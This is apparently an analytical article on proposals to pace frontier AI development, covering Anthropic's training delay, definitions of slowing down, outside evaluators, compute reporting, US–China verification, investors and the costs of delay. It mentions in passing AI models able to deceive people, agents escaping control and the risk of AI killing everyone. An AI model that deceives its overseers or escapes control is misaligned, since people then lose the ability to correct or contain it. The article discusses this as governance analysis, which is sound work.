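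Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had intended to begin pretraining its next model that month but will now wait until at least January, and longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has meanwhile moved staff to security and monitoring, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had useful work to do during the delay. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

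Amodei believes good practices spread through recruitment. He asks new employees who joined because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes in his second essay that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well persuade companies to let evaluators in, which slows them down only a little. It is less likely to persuade them to accept a delay, since many talented researchers also want to work on the best model.

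Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI safety, likes the recruitment effect but doubts the larger strategy. Anthropic argues that it has more influence on safety when it leads. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by trying to lead, Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful, and that it could influence them from second place too. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company in second place still has some influence. He and Mowshowitz disagree about whether Anthropic's standards are high enough to be worth the extra speed.

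### Deciding what to slow

A written agreement to slow down needs to define slowing down, and supporters define it in several ways. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, "The problem with getting pacing done is that no one knows what that means". Because the idea is vague, opponents can attack proposals that nobody has made, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring.

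*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. This definition fits the danger well, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Amodei defines pacing by process, in which companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm it. In an essay of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits, revised over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but there is no accepted scale for measuring that.

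The simplest definition of slowing down so far is a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to investors and competition with other companies.

A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose that each generation of models helps to build the next, and that no progress happens during the wait:

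| Wait | Time between generations if development takes 90 days | Time between generations if development takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 10 days |
| 14 days | 104 days | 24 days |
| 60 days | 150 days | 70 days |
| 90 days | 180 days | 100 days |

Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference when each generation of models takes three months to develop. If AI later cut that time to ten days, the same wait would more than halve the pace. The true effect is smaller in both cases, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait. Amodei fairly calls the rule a small first step. As Lotz describes it, the rule restricts research but not sales, so Anthropic can follow it without losing much revenue. That also makes it one of the easier rules for competitors to copy.

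The companies would still have to agree on when a model "advances the frontier". A company could release ten small improvements and say that none of them counted. Evaluators could decide which models count if the companies gave them the authority, but so far each company decides for itself.

### Checking that rivals comply

Outside evaluators working inside the companies come closest to a working answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Nolan reported the original promise of permanent access in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), though Anthropic could presumably withdraw it. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors get results only because the government can impose serious penalties.

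Evaluators could be useful in a slowdown even though, as Karpf rightly says, they can't force a company to do anything. If METR told Anthropic and OpenAI that both were keeping to the agreed limit, each would have a reason to keep doing so. If it reported that one had exceeded the limit, the other could do the same. Evaluators would need permission to tell a competitor what they had seen, and OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed shows how sensitive such communication is.

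Governments could also count computing power. The total number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the duration in seconds. California's law treats a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a large training run, so 100,000 of them would need:

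10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A forbidden run of this size would occupy only about 6% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, while the rest served customers as usual. Inspectors who only counted chips or measured a data centre's electricity could easily miss it. They would have to find out what the chips were doing from the company's records or staff.

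Part of a system for reporting computing power already exists. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations. In 2023, President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any limit on operations would have to fall over time as developers find ways to build more capable models with the same computing power.

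Checking is harder between countries. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) distinguishes methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. A government can use satellites to look for another country's large data centres, but it needs permission to inspect them. Researchers have also proposed chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of the computations they run. These would help a great deal, but they are far from routine use, and millions of existing chips lack the feature.

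### Developers outside the agreement

Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement. The other four companies could slow down without Meta for a while, but Meta has enough computing power to make substantial progress in that time. A federal law would be the most reliable way to include Meta.

In October the American companies' models were only six or seven months ahead of Chinese models at hacking. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up about a fifth of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it and probably leave Chinese developers ahead. A short slowdown is therefore possible without China, but a long one needs either China to take part or some other way of slowing Chinese developers.

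Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy by distillation and less advanced methods to steal. They would like to start with American rules and extend them internationally later. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

Amodei wants to preserve the American lead through export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. He supports three bills to protect that lead, including the Chip Security Act, which would enable exporters of advanced chips to verify where the chips are. The two aims may conflict, because China has less reason to accept American inspectors if America is trying to keep it behind. Even so, the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could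 use it to warn each other about escaped agents, but it would not limit what either side builds.

Open-weight models pose a separate problem, because users can keep improving the copies they already have. An agreement would have to take effect before anyone releases a dangerous model, and include the developers who plan to release one.

### Investors

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for restraint while his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares amid talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. Anthropic went public in November, and its leaders now have to explain every delay to shareholders who bought in expecting growth.

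The early evidence is mildly encouraging, because investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay. The shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before Amodei announced it. In early trading on the day of the announcement, they were up about 8%, at $98.85. A single day's price is weak evidence, since other news may have moved it, and six weeks is not very long.

Delaying training also costs a company less than it spends on computing during the delay, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on computing and infrastructure in six weeks. The larger cost comes later, if a rival has the better model in the spring.

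Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Their directors can therefore defend a delay in court more easily than directors of an ordinary company, but they can't stop investors from selling their shares. Shareholders would be much more reassured if competitors delayed too.

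### Washington

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would leave idle or unsold, rejected the predictions of disaster as unscientific. Basu summarised the terms when the companies went to the White House on 29 September as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Companies that depend on federal contracts and permits will find it hard to defy those terms.

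The companies need the government more for a slowdown than for any other form of cooperation. Only a law can bind Meta, remove most of the antitrust risk and back inspections with penalties. Amodei's second essay outlines such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development more generally. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

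This is an outline, not yet a bill. The balance of power in Washington is set to shift after the November elections, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions, but Trump could veto a law he disliked. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering making its own accord legally binding. That would make audits compulsory, but it would slow companies down only if an auditor could delay a model that failed.

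### The case against slowing down

Slowing down would also delay medical advances that could save lives. Amodei, who supports slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 15 million more deaths.

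Supporters of a slowdown can accept that figure. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so a year's delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade will think a reduction that large is likely, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% can't, because even eliminating it would lower the risk by only 0.1 points. Much of the disagreement between Huang and Amodei is about how large the risk is.

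A delay saves lives only if it reduces the risk. It could increase the risk if the careful companies wait and a careless one takes the lead. That is the main reason to oppose a slowdown by one company or country, but it applies less to a short delay by a company or country that is months ahead.

A full stop could also cause problems when it ends. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. For example, chipmakers would presumably keep producing chips during a pause in training, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and progress might jump suddenly. A steady limit on speed avoids most of this problem, which is one reason Amodei and Altman prefer pacing to a pause.

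Other objections are about who would be in charge. Karpf doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself, and the head of Cohere suspects the largest companies of protecting their position. Neither objection depends on AI being safe. Both critics could support a slowdown imposed by an elected government and still reject one arranged by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models provide plenty of useful evidence. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that extra time is valuable even if AI does most of the safety research, because that research would still take time. AI could do much more of it in a month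 than people could, which makes even a short delay more valuable, provided that companies assign enough computing power to the research. Neither the 14-day wait nor the delay until January obliges Anthropic to assign it.
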